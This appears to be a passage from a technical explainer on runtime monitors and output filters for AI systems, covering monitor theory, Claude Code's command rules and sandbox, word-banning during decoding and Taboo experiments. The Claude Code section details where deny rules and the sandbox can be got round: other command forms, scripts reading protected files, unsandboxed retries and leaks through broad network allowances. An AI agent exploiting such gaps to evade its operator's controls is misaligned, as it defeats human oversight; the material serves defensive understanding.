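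In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the program provide it, because the program may halt. Amer and colleagues note that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce more policies. In the file example, such a monitor could close the agent's open files itself.

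The theorem also explains why the read-then-send rule is only a substitute for the operator's goal of preventing leaks of confidential information. Whether a message leaks a file depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, which can't be determined from a single run. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter policy that implies there are none. The stricter policy also forbids some harmless messages. An agent that reads a public holiday calendar and then tries to send "Good morning" breaks the rule without leaking anything.

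A monitor that works by stopping the program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, because waiting any longer is a definite bad event. But the monitor can't enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is ten program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the eleventh.

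### When an exact monitor exists

A monitor must also determine, before each action, whether that action would complete a violation. Amer and colleagues proved in 2026 exactly when a computer can do this without error. They call a sequence of actions a trace, and start from a set of bad traces. If a trace is bad, so is every longer trace that begins with it. The empty trace, in which the program has done nothing, is never bad. Before each action, the monitor receives the trace so far and the proposed action, and either allows the action or stops the program.

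Their theorem is that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of bad traces is decidable. This means that some algorithm, given any finite trace, always finishes and correctly determines whether the trace is bad. The proof has two directions:

- If there is such an algorithm, the monitor can run it before every action and stop the program whenever the trace would become bad.
- If there is an exact monitor, we can use it to test any trace by feeding it the actions one at a time. The trace is bad if the monitor stops it at some point, and permitted otherwise. The trace is finite and the monitor always reaches a verdict, so the test always finishes.

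If the set of permitted traces is undecidable, every sound monitor cuts short infinitely many permitted traces, and every permissive monitor lets infinitely many bad ones run in full. The read-then-send rule is easy to decide, since one pass through the trace is enough to check it. The rule against closing files that aren't open is also easy to decide, although checking it requires a counter.

The simplest application is a list of harmful actions. A trace is bad if it contains an action on the list, so the monitor only has to compare each proposed action with the list. This check is exact if the operator has listed the harmful actions as definite symbols and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. The monitor then doesn't need to predict from a program's text what the program will do, which the same authors prove no filter can do without error for every program.

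The method stops working when the harm lies in what a message contains. Sending a message is an ordinary action, so the monitor would have to judge the text before delivery. Amer and colleagues show that if no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, no monitor on their delivery can be exact. The operator may still be able to intervene later. For example, if the message is a program that does harm when another computer runs it, a monitor on that computer can block the harmful action.

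### Command rules for a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Users can write rules that deny an action, allow it, or make the software ask them first. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. The software around the model enforces the rules, so they don't depend on the model following instructions.

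A rule about shell commands is a pattern that the software compares with the command's text. For example, a user might deny commands that begin with "git push", which uploads a programmer's changes to a shared server. If one line chains several commands, the software checks each one separately. It also strips certain prefixes, such as a time limit, that would otherwise hide the command's name.

Even so, different text can start the same program, and a rule written for one form may miss another. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, a deny rule covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule may enforce its text pattern perfectly and still let the unwanted action through, much as the bank's filter did with a paraphrased promise.

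Rules about files have a similar gap. A rule against reading a password file covers the agent's built-in file tools and the common file commands that the software recognizes, but not a script that opens the file itself. If a read-then-send monitor relied on such rules, it would record the script's read as "other", stay in its first state, and permit the next send, even though its automaton processed the recorded symbols correctly.

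Claude Code also has a sandbox, which controls what commands do, however they are written. A command's process can open a file or connect to a network only through the operating system, which can block the attempt. As Anthropic explains, permission decisions depend on the command's text and, in one mode, on a second model's judgment, while the sandbox restricts the running process. The restriction holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

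This is much closer to the monitor in the theorem, but the three conditions still need checking, starting with whether the list of harmful actions is complete. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and the list of approved network addresses starts empty. But the commands can read almost every file on the computer, including stored passwords, unless the user lists the files to protect.

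The second condition, that the monitor observes every action, is only partly met. The sandbox is off by default. When on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's own file and web tools run outside it under the permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. The sandbox normally checks which site a command connects to but does not inspect encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that approving a broad site such as github.com can let data leak out.

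The sandbox does not always stop an action. A command that fails inside it may be retried outside it, in some modes after the user approves. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default. Users can change both behaviors. The sandbox does block commands from editing the agent's settings files, because such an edit could give a command more access. Schneider's monitors need the same protection, because a program that can change a monitor's state can disable the monitor.

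The sandbox can ban certain reads and connections at all times, but it doesn't enforce the read-then-send rule, because its restrictions don't tighten after a command reads a confidential file. Anthropic advises restricting both file and network access, since an agent without network limits could send out secret keys it had read. Fixed bans can prevent the same leak without recording any history, but they also block a send that comes before any read.

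A developer could try to add the missing state with a hook, a custom program that Claude Code runs before the agent uses a tool. The hook could record the first confidential read and refuse every later send. Storing that fact is easy, but recognizing reads and sends is harder, because for a shell command the hook inspects the command's text. Schneider similarly warned in 2000 that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all.

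For a coding agent, the definition also needs an exception. When the model runs on its maker's servers, the agent has to send a file's text there before the model can work on it. A rule against sending anything after a read would stop the agent at its first file, so the operator has to decide which recipients to trust.

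## Banning words while a language model writes

The filter for "cut the wire" was simple partly because each word was a single token. In real vocabularies, several token sequences can spell the same word, so a filter that bans only some of those sequences can let through a word its user listed.

### One word, nine spellings

Suppose an operator is tired of a model that calls everything a "rich tapestry" and bans "tapestry". In an invented vocabulary, the tokens that can help to spell the word are "tapestry", "tap", "tape", "estry", "stry" and the single letters. Together they allow nine spellings, including these four:

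- tapestry
- tap + estry
- tape + stry
- t + a + p + e + s + t + r + y

Masking the token "tapestry" leaves the model eight other ways to produce the word. The masked token's probability goes to the rest of the vocabulary, including "tap". After "tap", the most likely next token may well be "estry", in which case the banned word still appears in the output.

Masking all the pieces blocks every spelling of the banned word, but it also removes tokens that other words need. The model loses the usual way to write "tap water" and "tape measure", along with "estry", which ends "forestry" and "ancestry", and "stry", which ends "industry" and "pastry". Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of "catatonic". If it splits into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on the first token removes every word that begins with the token "cat". *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models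 playing the word game Taboo, tested masking every token that begins a banned word's stem and reports that this sometimes suppressed suitable words too.

Banning whole sequences avoids this damage, because "tap" stays available and the filter blocks only "estry" after it. But the software then needs a complete list of sequences, and common tools don't make one. vLLM runs each banned word through the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, once as written and once with a space in front, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word at the start of a text and the same word in mid-sentence. It bans the second version only if that version starts with a different token and has the same number of tokens as the first. If a vocabulary had " tapestry" as one token but split "tapestry" into two, vLLM would ban only the two-token version, and the model could still use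 the word in the middle of any sentence.

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run models, has a similar setting. Its documentation, quoted in the company forum thread *Exclude words from GPT-2 generate( )*, has users supply lists of token numbers made by encoding each word with a space in front, which bans one spelling of each word.

### An exact mask built from characters

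The remedy is to check characters and ignore how tokens divide them. It has four steps:

1. Build the Aho–Corasick machine for the list, with single characters as its symbols.
2. While the model writes, keep track of the machine's state after the text so far.
3. Before each new token, take every token in the vocabulary and run its characters through the machine, starting from the current state. If any character leads to a blocked state, mask the token.
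4. Let the software pick from the remaining tokens, and move the machine along the characters of the token it picked.

Step 3 has to check every character of a token, not just the last. For example, a vocabulary might contain the token "estry," (including the comma). After "tap", this token enters the blocked state at the "y" and leaves it at the comma, so checking only the last character would miss "tapestry".

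The machine for "tapestry" has eight live states, one for each number of letters matched so far, from zero to seven. This table shows what happens to four tokens in four of those states.

| Letters matched so far | "tapestry" | "estry" | "stry" | "y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | **masked** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| tap | **masked** | **masked** | allowed | allowed |
| tape | **masked** | allowed | **masked** | allowed |
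| tapestr | **masked** | allowed | allowed | **masked** |

All nine spellings end in one of these four tokens, and the mask removes that token only when it would complete the word. After "for", the model has not begun to spell "tapestry", so it can still write "forestry".

The mask is exact because step 3 masks every token that would complete a banned string and no others. The machine's state depends only on the characters written so far, so it is the same however the text is split into tokens. As long as the model may always end its text, it always has at least one token available.

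But the mask blocks only the token that would complete a banned string. If "tapestry" is banned, a model that has written "tapestr" letter by letter can't add "y", but it may go on to write "tapestries", which doesn't contain the banned string. Paech and colleagues cite a benchmark in which translation models got around banned words with small spelling changes or closely related forms. An operator who wants to block such variants has to list them or list a stem they share, such as "tapestr".

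### Koo and colleagues' version

Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, generalize this idea. They start with a transducer, a finite automaton that also writes output as it moves. Theirs reads tokens and writes characters. It has a root state and, for each token in the vocabulary, a loop that leaves the root, writes the token's characters one by one, and returns. The loop for "estry" writes e, s, t, r and y, and reads the token on its last arrow. To save space, loops that begin with the same characters share their first arrows.

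Every path through this transducer is a series of complete loops, in any order, so it turns any sequence of tokens into exactly the text they spell. Koo and colleagues then compose the transducer with an automaton that reads characters, so that the transducer's output becomes the automaton's input. The result is a single automaton that reads tokens and accepts a sequence exactly when the character automaton accepts the text it spells.

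For the ban on "tapestry", composition produces the table above. From the state "tap", the loop for "estry" would lead to the blocked state, so the combined machine has no "estry" arrow from "tap", and the software masks that token.

The construction handles any pattern that a finite automaton can recognize, and Koo and colleagues extend it to many of the nested patterns that need a stack. They used it mainly to make models follow a format. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the mask raised the share of responses in the required format from 9 to 100 percent.

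They also show why a filter should allow every way of splitting a permitted string into tokens. In their example, a model can write "foo(123)" as two different token sequences, with scores of 0.4 and 0.2, or "bar(456)" as two others, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. A filter that allows only sequences whose tokens line up with the brackets removes the ones scored 0.4 and 0.1, so "bar(456)" scores highest even though the model favored "foo(123)".

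A complete table has one entry for each pair of a state and a token. For "tapestry" and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that makes 800,000 entries. A list of 10,000 eight-letter words has up to 70,001 live states, which makes about seven billion entries, or 875 megabytes at one bit each. Koo and colleagues ran into the same problem with wildcards, which match nearly any character. A state that allows a wildcard has almost as many arrows as the vocabulary has tokens, and so does nearly every state in a blocklist's machine.

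They solved this by storing ready-made masks that cover large groups of tokens at once. A blocklist can similarly use one shared mask for all tokens that contain a whole banned string, because those tokens are masked in every state. Each state then needs only a short list of extra tokens that would finish a string already begun.

Good software can constrain a model's output in far less time than the model takes to produce a token. In 2024, Koo and colleagues' system took a few microseconds per step, compared with tens of microseconds for Outlines, an existing library for constrained output. Preparation times differed more. Outlines took tens of seconds to prepare a mask for JSON, a common format for structured data, while the new system took a few milliseconds.

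*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a newer method whose time per step doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, because the vocabulary affects only the preparation. According to Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, the serving program SGLang can use either Outlines or a newer library called XGrammar, which vLLM can also use.

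Developers mostly use these libraries to enforce formats, but the libraries could also enforce a blocklist. A finite automaton can recognize the texts that contain no listed string, so a regular expression can describe them, although it may be very long. The settings made for banning words are easier to use but, as vLLM's code shows, less exact.

### Letting the model write, then going back

Another approach is to let the model write freely and intervene only when it completes a banned string. Paech and colleagues built such a system, the Antislop Sampler, to remove phrases that language models overuse. They found that the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B as in human text.

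The sampler records each token and the model's probabilities at that position. After each new token, it checks the text for banned patterns. If it finds one, it goes back to the token where the pattern began, lowers that token's probability, and samples again. Because it acts only on a complete pattern, "cat" followed by "alog" doesn't trigger the ban on "catatonic".

Waiting also makes it easier to ban whole words. The sampler ignores a listed word that has a letter directly before or after it, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation". When it finds a banned word, it backtracks and removes the word itself. A mask could apply the same rule only after the model had written "cat", by blocking spaces, punctuation and the option to stop, which would push the model into writing "cats" or "cation".

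The ban has an adjustable strength s between 0 and 1. The sampler changes the probability p of the pattern's first token to

p × 10^(−10s)

and then rescales. A strength of 0.2 divides the probability by 100, and a strength of 1 divides it by ten billion. The sampler also drops any token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the leading token's, which keeps it from picking nonsense.

In a worked example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banned list. The ban strength is 0.2, and a cutoff removes any word less than a tenth as likely as the top one. After writing "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.0005. The ban reduces 0.99 to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, so the cutoff removes it and the sampler picks "Tapestry" again. The sampler then ignores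 the match at that position, because otherwise it would backtrack forever.

This soft ban is deliberately inexact, because an operator who dislikes "tapestry" as a cliché probably still wants the model to be able to write essays about tapestries. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90 percent of the listed patterns in ordinary writing but allowed them when a prompt required a story that used the phrase three times. The soft ban wouldn't work for the bank, whose lawyers want "guaranteed returns" blocked however high a probability the model assigns it.

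At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern in the tests. An operator who needs a guarantee should still check the settings. According to a comment in one of the released configuration files, some listed patterns will remain if the sampler finds no coherent alternative. Users can turn on an option that relaxes the other sampling limits in such cases.

Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with token banning on 1,000 writing prompts, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 graded the results for grammar, coherence, repetition and overall quality. Unfiltered Gemma-3-12B scored 67.8 out of 100, and the sampler scored slightly higher. Token banning scored 28 with the longest list, and its output was repetitive, misspelled and often incoherent. Paech and colleagues judged token banning unusable even with the 2,000-pattern list.

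This is good evidence against banning first tokens, which is about the crudest kind of mask. The experiment didn't include a mask built from characters, which would have allowed "cat" and blocked only the continuation "atonic".

The sampler's main drawback is speed. It cut the text produced per second by 69 percent with 1,000 patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000, because it may backtrack hundreds of times in one text. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Their faster version generates text in chunks and checks for patterns only after each chunk, so it does more work than necessary. They also used the sampler's corrections to train the model to avoid the patterns. With the 8,000-pattern list, the trained model used the patterns 83 percent less often, with almost no loss of quality and no backtracking, but this training doesn't guarantee that the patterns never appear.

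Backtracking can also handle patterns with no fixed wording. Paech and colleagues used regular expressions to eliminate the construction "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of another model, Qwen3-4B. In all these cases the operator is happy for the meaning to get through, and the ban on "a voice barely above a whisper" is meant to produce a paraphrase.

### An exact mask still changes the odds

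Suppose a model has written "On the wall hung a" and gives the next token "tap" a probability of 0.9 and "rug" a probability of 0.1. After "tap", it gives "estry" a probability of 0.99. The blocklist bans "tapestry" but nothing that might follow "rug".

The exact mask does nothing at first, because "tap" on its own is permitted, and the model writes "tap" nine times in ten. The mask then removes "estry", and the model has to continue with something else, so 90 percent of the answers have a tap, or perhaps a tape measure, on the wall. The mask is exact in the sense defined earlier, but without it the model would almost never write about a tap.

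We can compare this with running the model without a filter and discarding every answer that contains the banned word. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 would begin with "tap". We would discard the 891 of those that go on to "tapestry", leaving nine, and keep all 100 answers with "rug". "Tap" would therefore begin nine of the remaining 109 answers, or about 8.3 percent.

Statisticians call this conditioning on a permitted output. *AdapTrack* (2025) explains that this is a natural target because it preserves the ratios between the probabilities of permitted texts, which a mask doesn't do. For example, if one permitted text is twice as likely as another under the unfiltered model, it is still twice as likely after conditioning.

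Backtracking errs in the other direction. After the model writes "tap", it completes "tapestry" 99 percent of the time. The sampler then goes back and, at full strength, almost entirely rules out "tap" at that position, so the model writes "rug" instead. "Tap" stays in the text only when the first attempt avoids "estry", which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

| Method | "tap" | "rug" |
|---|---|---|
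| Exact mask | 90% | 10% |
| Conditioning | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Backtracking, full strength | 0.9% | 99.1% |

For this sentence, backtracking comes much closer to the target than the mask does, which may partly explain why the sampler's output scored well.

Özgü and colleagues give an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A string starting with 0 must be 00000, while a string starting with 1 may continue in any way. This rule permits 17 strings, all equally likely under the model, so conditioning on the rule gives each a probability of 1/17. A mask gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the rest.

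The correct adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines the survival probability h of a text as the chance that the unfiltered model, continuing from there, ends up with a permitted output. The conditioned probability of a token v is then

P(v | text, permitted) = P(v | text) × h(text followed by v) / h(text)

In the example, h is 0.01 after "tap" and 1 after "rug". Before either word, h is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The formula gives "tap" a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, which is 0.083, as before. A mask omits the factor h for every token it allows.

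Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that a mask gives the right probabilities at a given step exactly when all the allowed tokens have the same survival probability. For a blocklist of rare phrases, this condition nearly holds at almost every step, because the survival probability is close to 1 whichever token comes next. It fails when one token makes a banned phrase nearly certain, which happens often if the list consists of phrases the model uses often, as Antislop's lists do.

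The bias is much larger for strict formats. Nie and colleagues measured the gap between masking and conditioning by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two methods give to any set of outputs. The gap was 0.996 out of a possible 1 for short strings of nested brackets with the model Qwen3-8B, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small sets of permitted JSON texts. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, report that Outlines, XGrammar and, as far as they know, OpenAI's API mask one step at a time, so all have this bias.

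### What it costs to correct the odds

The formula is hard to apply because software can't compute h for a language model, whose next-token probabilities depend on the whole text so far. If they depended only on the automaton's state, a short calculation would give h for every state, since a blocklist's automaton is small. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, point out that the dependence on the whole text rules out this shortcut even when the constraint is a finite automaton. For nested formats, Nie and colleagues prove that even with a very simple model, computing h exactly is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody expects a fast method.

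The simplest correct method is rejection sampling, which generates whole answers until one contains no banned string, as the comparison did. It needs 1/h attempts on average, or about nine for the sentence about the wall. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee of how many attempts a particular case will take.

Rejection sampling is practical for rare phrases. If each sentence from the bank's chatbot had an independent 0.6 percent chance of containing "guaranteed returns", a 100-sentence answer would be clean 55 percent of the time, and getting a clean one would take 1.8 attempts on average. With a list of 8,000 favorite phrases that turn up hundreds of times in a text, rejection sampling would almost never produce a clean answer.

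CARS, a method by Parys and colleagues, reduces the waste by recording every forbidden continuation it finds and subtracting its probability from later attempts. In the example, CARS needs only one failed attempt to record that "estry" may not follow "tap", and it then lowers the probability of "tap" to 0.083 for all later attempts. The answers it accepts follow the conditioned probabilities exactly.

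In a test where a model wrote database queries, CARS needed 1.11 attempts per query, compared with 2.06 for plain rejection. Its queries returned the right results 57.8 percent of the time, versus 52.5 percent for masking, so correcting the odds made the answers more accurate as well as more faithful to the model.

CARS is less promising for blocklists. Parys and colleagues found that it struggles when forbidden outputs are spread over many different beginnings, because each failure rules out very little. A banned phrase can appear after almost any beginning. If "tapestry" appears in the fortieth sentence of one attempt, that does little to help the next attempt, which will have a different fortieth sentence.

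Other methods are faster but approximate. Nie and colleagues tried looking one token ahead, adding up the probabilities of the tokens that would be allowed after each candidate. To avoid running the model again for every candidate, they reuse the probabilities from the current position. This slowed generation by less than 1 percent and closed 14 percent of the gap on a bracket test, though it made some JSON formats worse. It wouldn't help with the tap on the wall. Directly after "hung a", the token "estry" has almost no probability, so banning it barely changes the estimate for "tap", which stays about the same as the estimate for "rug".

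Dang and colleagues train a second, much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. The simple model has a limited number of hidden states, so software can combine it with a finite automaton and compute its survival probabilities exactly. These probabilities guide the language model as it extends a set of partial answers in parallel, while the software drops poor answers and copies good ones. With 16 partial answers, the method produced correct function calls (requests to outside software) 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent when a plain mask guided the answers. Generating each token took 1.08 times as long with a mask as with no filter, and 3 to 10 times as long with the new method, depending on the size of the simple model.

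*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) also corrects for the bias of masking, but saves time by checking only some of the tokens at each step. This helps most when each check is slow. Checking a token against a blocklist takes a few table lookups, so the method would save little time here.

The correction that takes the least computation so far comes from Özgü and colleagues. They had a model write 1,000 texts without a filter, noted which were valid, and trained a small program to predict h from the candidate token and the state of the software that checks the format. Training took at most five minutes per format. On 14 formats for short formulas, a standard measure of distance put the corrected probabilities on average four to five times closer to the conditioned ones than a mask's were. The simpler version of the correction took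 2.52 seconds per text, compared with 2.97 for a plain mask, probably because the mask more often forced the model into long detours. An older method that corrects itself from sample to sample took 16.62 seconds. The results on database queries were mixed, and the plain mask came closest on one of the four.

A blocklist filter could use the state of its Aho–Corasick machine in the same way, but the state leaves out most of the context. The machine is in the state "tap" both after "On the wall hung a tap" and after "She turned on the tap". The banned word is almost certain to follow in the first case and very unlikely in the second. A correction based on the state alone has to use one average for both, so the model would still write "tap" too often after "On the wall hung a" and too rarely after "She turned on the".

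## Taboo: describing a word without the banned words

A decoder can keep listed words out of a model's text, but the text may still convey their meaning. In the party game Taboo, one player describes a target word without using it or the related words on a card, and another player tries to guess it. The description succeeds only if it conveys the target word's meaning.

*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which the language model Llama-3.1-405B both gives the clues and guesses. The target is "ugly", and the card bans "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The first clue describes something "not pleasing to the eye". This is within the rules, although "not pleasing" means much the same as the banned "displeasing". The guess is "eyesore", which is close but wrong.

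### Four ways to ban the words

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues compared several kinds of ban in *Don't Say It!*, the 2026 study whose mask on word stems came up earlier. They copied 194 cards from an Italian version of the board game and had two small models write descriptions of at most 30 words. One was Google's Gemma 3 4B. The other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran both with and without a stretch of written reasoning before its answer. They imposed the bans in four ways:

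- **Prompt.** The instructions listed the banned words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- **Stem mask.** The software masked every token that could begin a banned word or one of its relatives.
- **Backtracking.** As with the Antislop Sampler, the software went back only after the model had completed a banned word, which here meant any word with a banned stem.
- **Steering.** A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's internal activity into components, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers found the component that responded most strongly to each banned word, then pushed the model's activity away from those components as it wrote. The prompt didn't mention the banned words.

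The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules by avoiding the target word, the banned words, and any relatives of the banned words.

| Ban | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Stem mask | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Backtracking | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Steering | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

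With no ban, about two thirds of Gemma's descriptions broke the rules, so the cards do list words that the model would naturally choose. Prompting prevented most violations but does not guarantee compliance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines such failures with requests like naming the capital of France without using the word "Paris". The instruction has to counteract the question, which makes "Paris" more likely. It lowered the word's probability substantially when models obeyed, but much less or not at all when they failed.

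Gemma's only remaining failures under the mask and under backtracking were descriptions that contained the target word, which was not on the banned list. The prompt didn't forbid it either, because the researchers wanted to see how often models would make this mistake without a warning. Gemma leaked the target in 1.5 percent of descriptions under the mask and 3.6 percent under backtracking. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b leaked it in 17.5 percent under either constraint, compared with 3.1 percent when prompted. One likely reason is that blocking the related words shifts their probability to the remaining words, including the target. In a real game the describer would lose at once, but the filter had enforced its list. Adding the target to the list would stop the leaks.

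The near-perfect scores may be too high because Candussio and colleagues used the same language software to enforce the ban and to check for violations. If the software failed to recognize a relative of a banned word, both the filter and the check would miss it.

### Banning stems

Taboo players may not use words closely related to a banned word, such as those that share its stem, the part that stays the same when the ending changes. A list of exact strings enforces this rule poorly in a language with many endings.

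*Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to translate from English into Czech while avoiding a list of words supplied with each sentence. Only 9 percent of the listed words appeared as written, but another 25 percent appeared in a different form. For example, the list banned "tvrdil" ("claimed") and the model wrote "tvrdí" ("claims"). In another case, a quotation mark before a banned word changed how the word split into tokens, and it appeared in the translation.

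They then trained a model on stems instead. This narrowed the gap between exact matches and other forms from 25 points to 17, but the share of listed words that still appeared in some form rose from 34 to 39 percent, and translation quality fell. Both models had only learned to avoid the listed words, and nothing in the software blocked those words.

The stem mask in the Taboo study blocks any word with a banned stem, as long as the word starts a new token. It removes every token that begins with the stem and every token that the stem begins with. The word would have to start with one of these tokens, so the mask works however the word is split. The same mask applies at every step, so the filter doesn't need to track earlier text.

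This simplicity makes the mask strict. A ban on "miseria" ("misery") also removes the token "mi", an ordinary Italian word for "me". One card has the target "accipicchia" (an exclamation of surprise) and bans the phrase "per la miseria". The software split the phrase into words and treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as banned stems. It masked 2,171 tokens for that card, including common prepositions and articles and the word "larghezza" ("width"). On average, it masked 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of 262,145.

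Backtracking allowed "per" and "la" on that card because it banned no tokens in advance. An Aho–Corasick machine with the whole phrase as one entry would also have allowed them. However, it would have missed words related to "miseria" unless the list included them.

### Whether anyone could guess the word

Candussio and colleagues first used the two models as judges. Each judge read a description without seeing the card, and the description passed if the target's first token was among the judge's ten most likely next tokens. The table gives the percentage of Gemma's descriptions that passed.

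| Ban on the description | Gemma as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 9.3 |
| Prompt | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| Stem mask | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Backtracking | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| Steering | 21.1 | 5.7 |

With Gemma as judge, the two decoding constraints kept about 70 percent of the success rate of descriptions written with no ban, while prompting kept less than half. The researchers suggest that blocking the obvious words during decoding leads a model to more precise paraphrases, while telling it to avoid them makes it too cautious and its descriptions uninformative. Even the stem mask, which removed many harmless words, did about as well as backtracking.

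Leaks can't explain the mask's advantage over prompting, since Gemma leaked the target equally often in both conditions. But the advantage amounts to about 34 cards against 22, so some of it may be chance. The results for gpt-oss-20b are harder to interpret. Without reasoning, its constrained descriptions also beat its prompted ones when Gemma was the judge, by about 24 percent to 19, but they leaked the target far more often. When gpt-oss-20b was the judge, the prompted descriptions did slightly better.

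We can learn little about enforced bans from the steering result, because about 43 percent of the steered descriptions still contained a banned word or a word related to one, which would make the target easier to guess.

Eight people also tried to guess targets from the models' descriptions. They guessed correctly 24 times out of 63 (38.1 percent) with the decoding constraints, 9 out of 29 (31.0 percent) with steering and 15 out of 64 (23.4 percent) with prompting. The constraints again did better than prompting, but the samples are small. The study doesn't report human guesses for descriptions written with no ban, so these figures don't measure how much the ban itself lowered the success rate.

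Some descriptions would have failed even without banned words. Gemma described "semolino" (semolina) as a small drop of salty liquid under a decoding constraint, and as a bump on the skin under steering. These errors are unrelated, so the model may not have known the word. The researchers flagged 25 of the 160 entries for an inappropriate description. A list of banned Italian words doesn't block their translations, and about 6 percent of the constrained descriptions and 45 percent of the steered ones slipped into other languages, mostly English, French and Spanish.

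### Better players

The same eight people wrote their own descriptions for other cards, and their colleagues guessed far more of the words. When the writers had time to think, their written descriptions led to the right word 85 percent of the time, and 97.5 percent followed the rules, including the rule about relatives. Spontaneous, spoken-style descriptions led to the right word 95 percent of the time, but only 82 percent followed the rules.

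This is strong evidence that a Taboo card leaves enough words to identify the target. It also suggests that the models' descriptions score low mostly because of the models rather than the banned words.

The judges were also weak. Gemma placed the target in its top ten for only 25 percent of the considered human descriptions and 10 percent of the spontaneous ones, although people guessed the target from nearly all of them. It never ranked the target first for its own descriptions, even with no ban. The method may partly explain this, because it checks only the next token, and a model might write an article or "The word is" before its answer. The judges' scores are therefore more useful for comparing bans than for estimating how much meaning survived.

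Larger models can name a word from a description much more reliably. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that Llama-3-70B produced the exact word for 79.5 percent of definition-like descriptions after one worked example, and 89.5 percent after 24. But those descriptions could use related words that Taboo would ban.

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Taboo itself, using the version in clembench, a set of dialogue games. A program checks that each clue avoids the banned words. The guesser gets up to three attempts, with a new clue after each wrong guess. Under the scoring rule in *Clembench* (2023), a correct first guess earns 100 points, a correct second guess 50 and a correct third about 33. The final score is the average multiplied by the share of games that the model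 completed properly.

In 20 Italian games, with three related words banned in each, the scores were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 48 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100, which means it conveyed the target word with its first clue in every game and never used a banned word. People who played an earlier set of the Taboo games averaged 80.5, according to Schlangen and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because the words differed.

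These games were in some ways easier than the Italian cards, with shorter lists and new clues after wrong guesses. Each model also played with a copy of itself, which may share associations that a human guesser wouldn't. But a perfect score on first clues is hard to explain unless the clues convey the meaning, and the weak results for Gemma 3 4B don't show that a short word list can block an idea.

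### Using bans to produce paraphrases

Some researchers ban words to make a model express the same meaning in different words. Jon and colleagues give the example of a system that has translated a sentence as "He dodged the ball." With "dodge" banned, it should produce something like "He avoided the ball." *ParaBank* (2019) describes applying such constraints to hundreds of millions of sentences to build a collection of paraphrases. *GRS* (2022) uses them to simplify text. In one example, the software bans "massive" and "announcement", and the model has to restate the sentence without them.

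To test how far paraphrasing can go, Jon and colleagues had a model translate 50 English sentences into Czech, then discouraged it from reusing any of the content words in its first translation. They scored the new versions by their overlap with up to 1,000 human translations of each sentence, so a good paraphrase had a fair chance of matching one.

The score was 46.5 out of 100 with no ban and 46.0 under a mild ban, when 73 percent of the original words still appeared. It fell to 26.8 when 30 percent of the words remained, and was 8.7 under the strictest setting of another method, which left 9 percent. A second quality measure, which doesn't depend on exact overlap, also fell sharply.

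A ban can damage a sentence's meaning if it removes nearly all the words a model would use to express that meaning. A Taboo card bans only a few words, and a good describer can work around them.

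## Filters against copying training text

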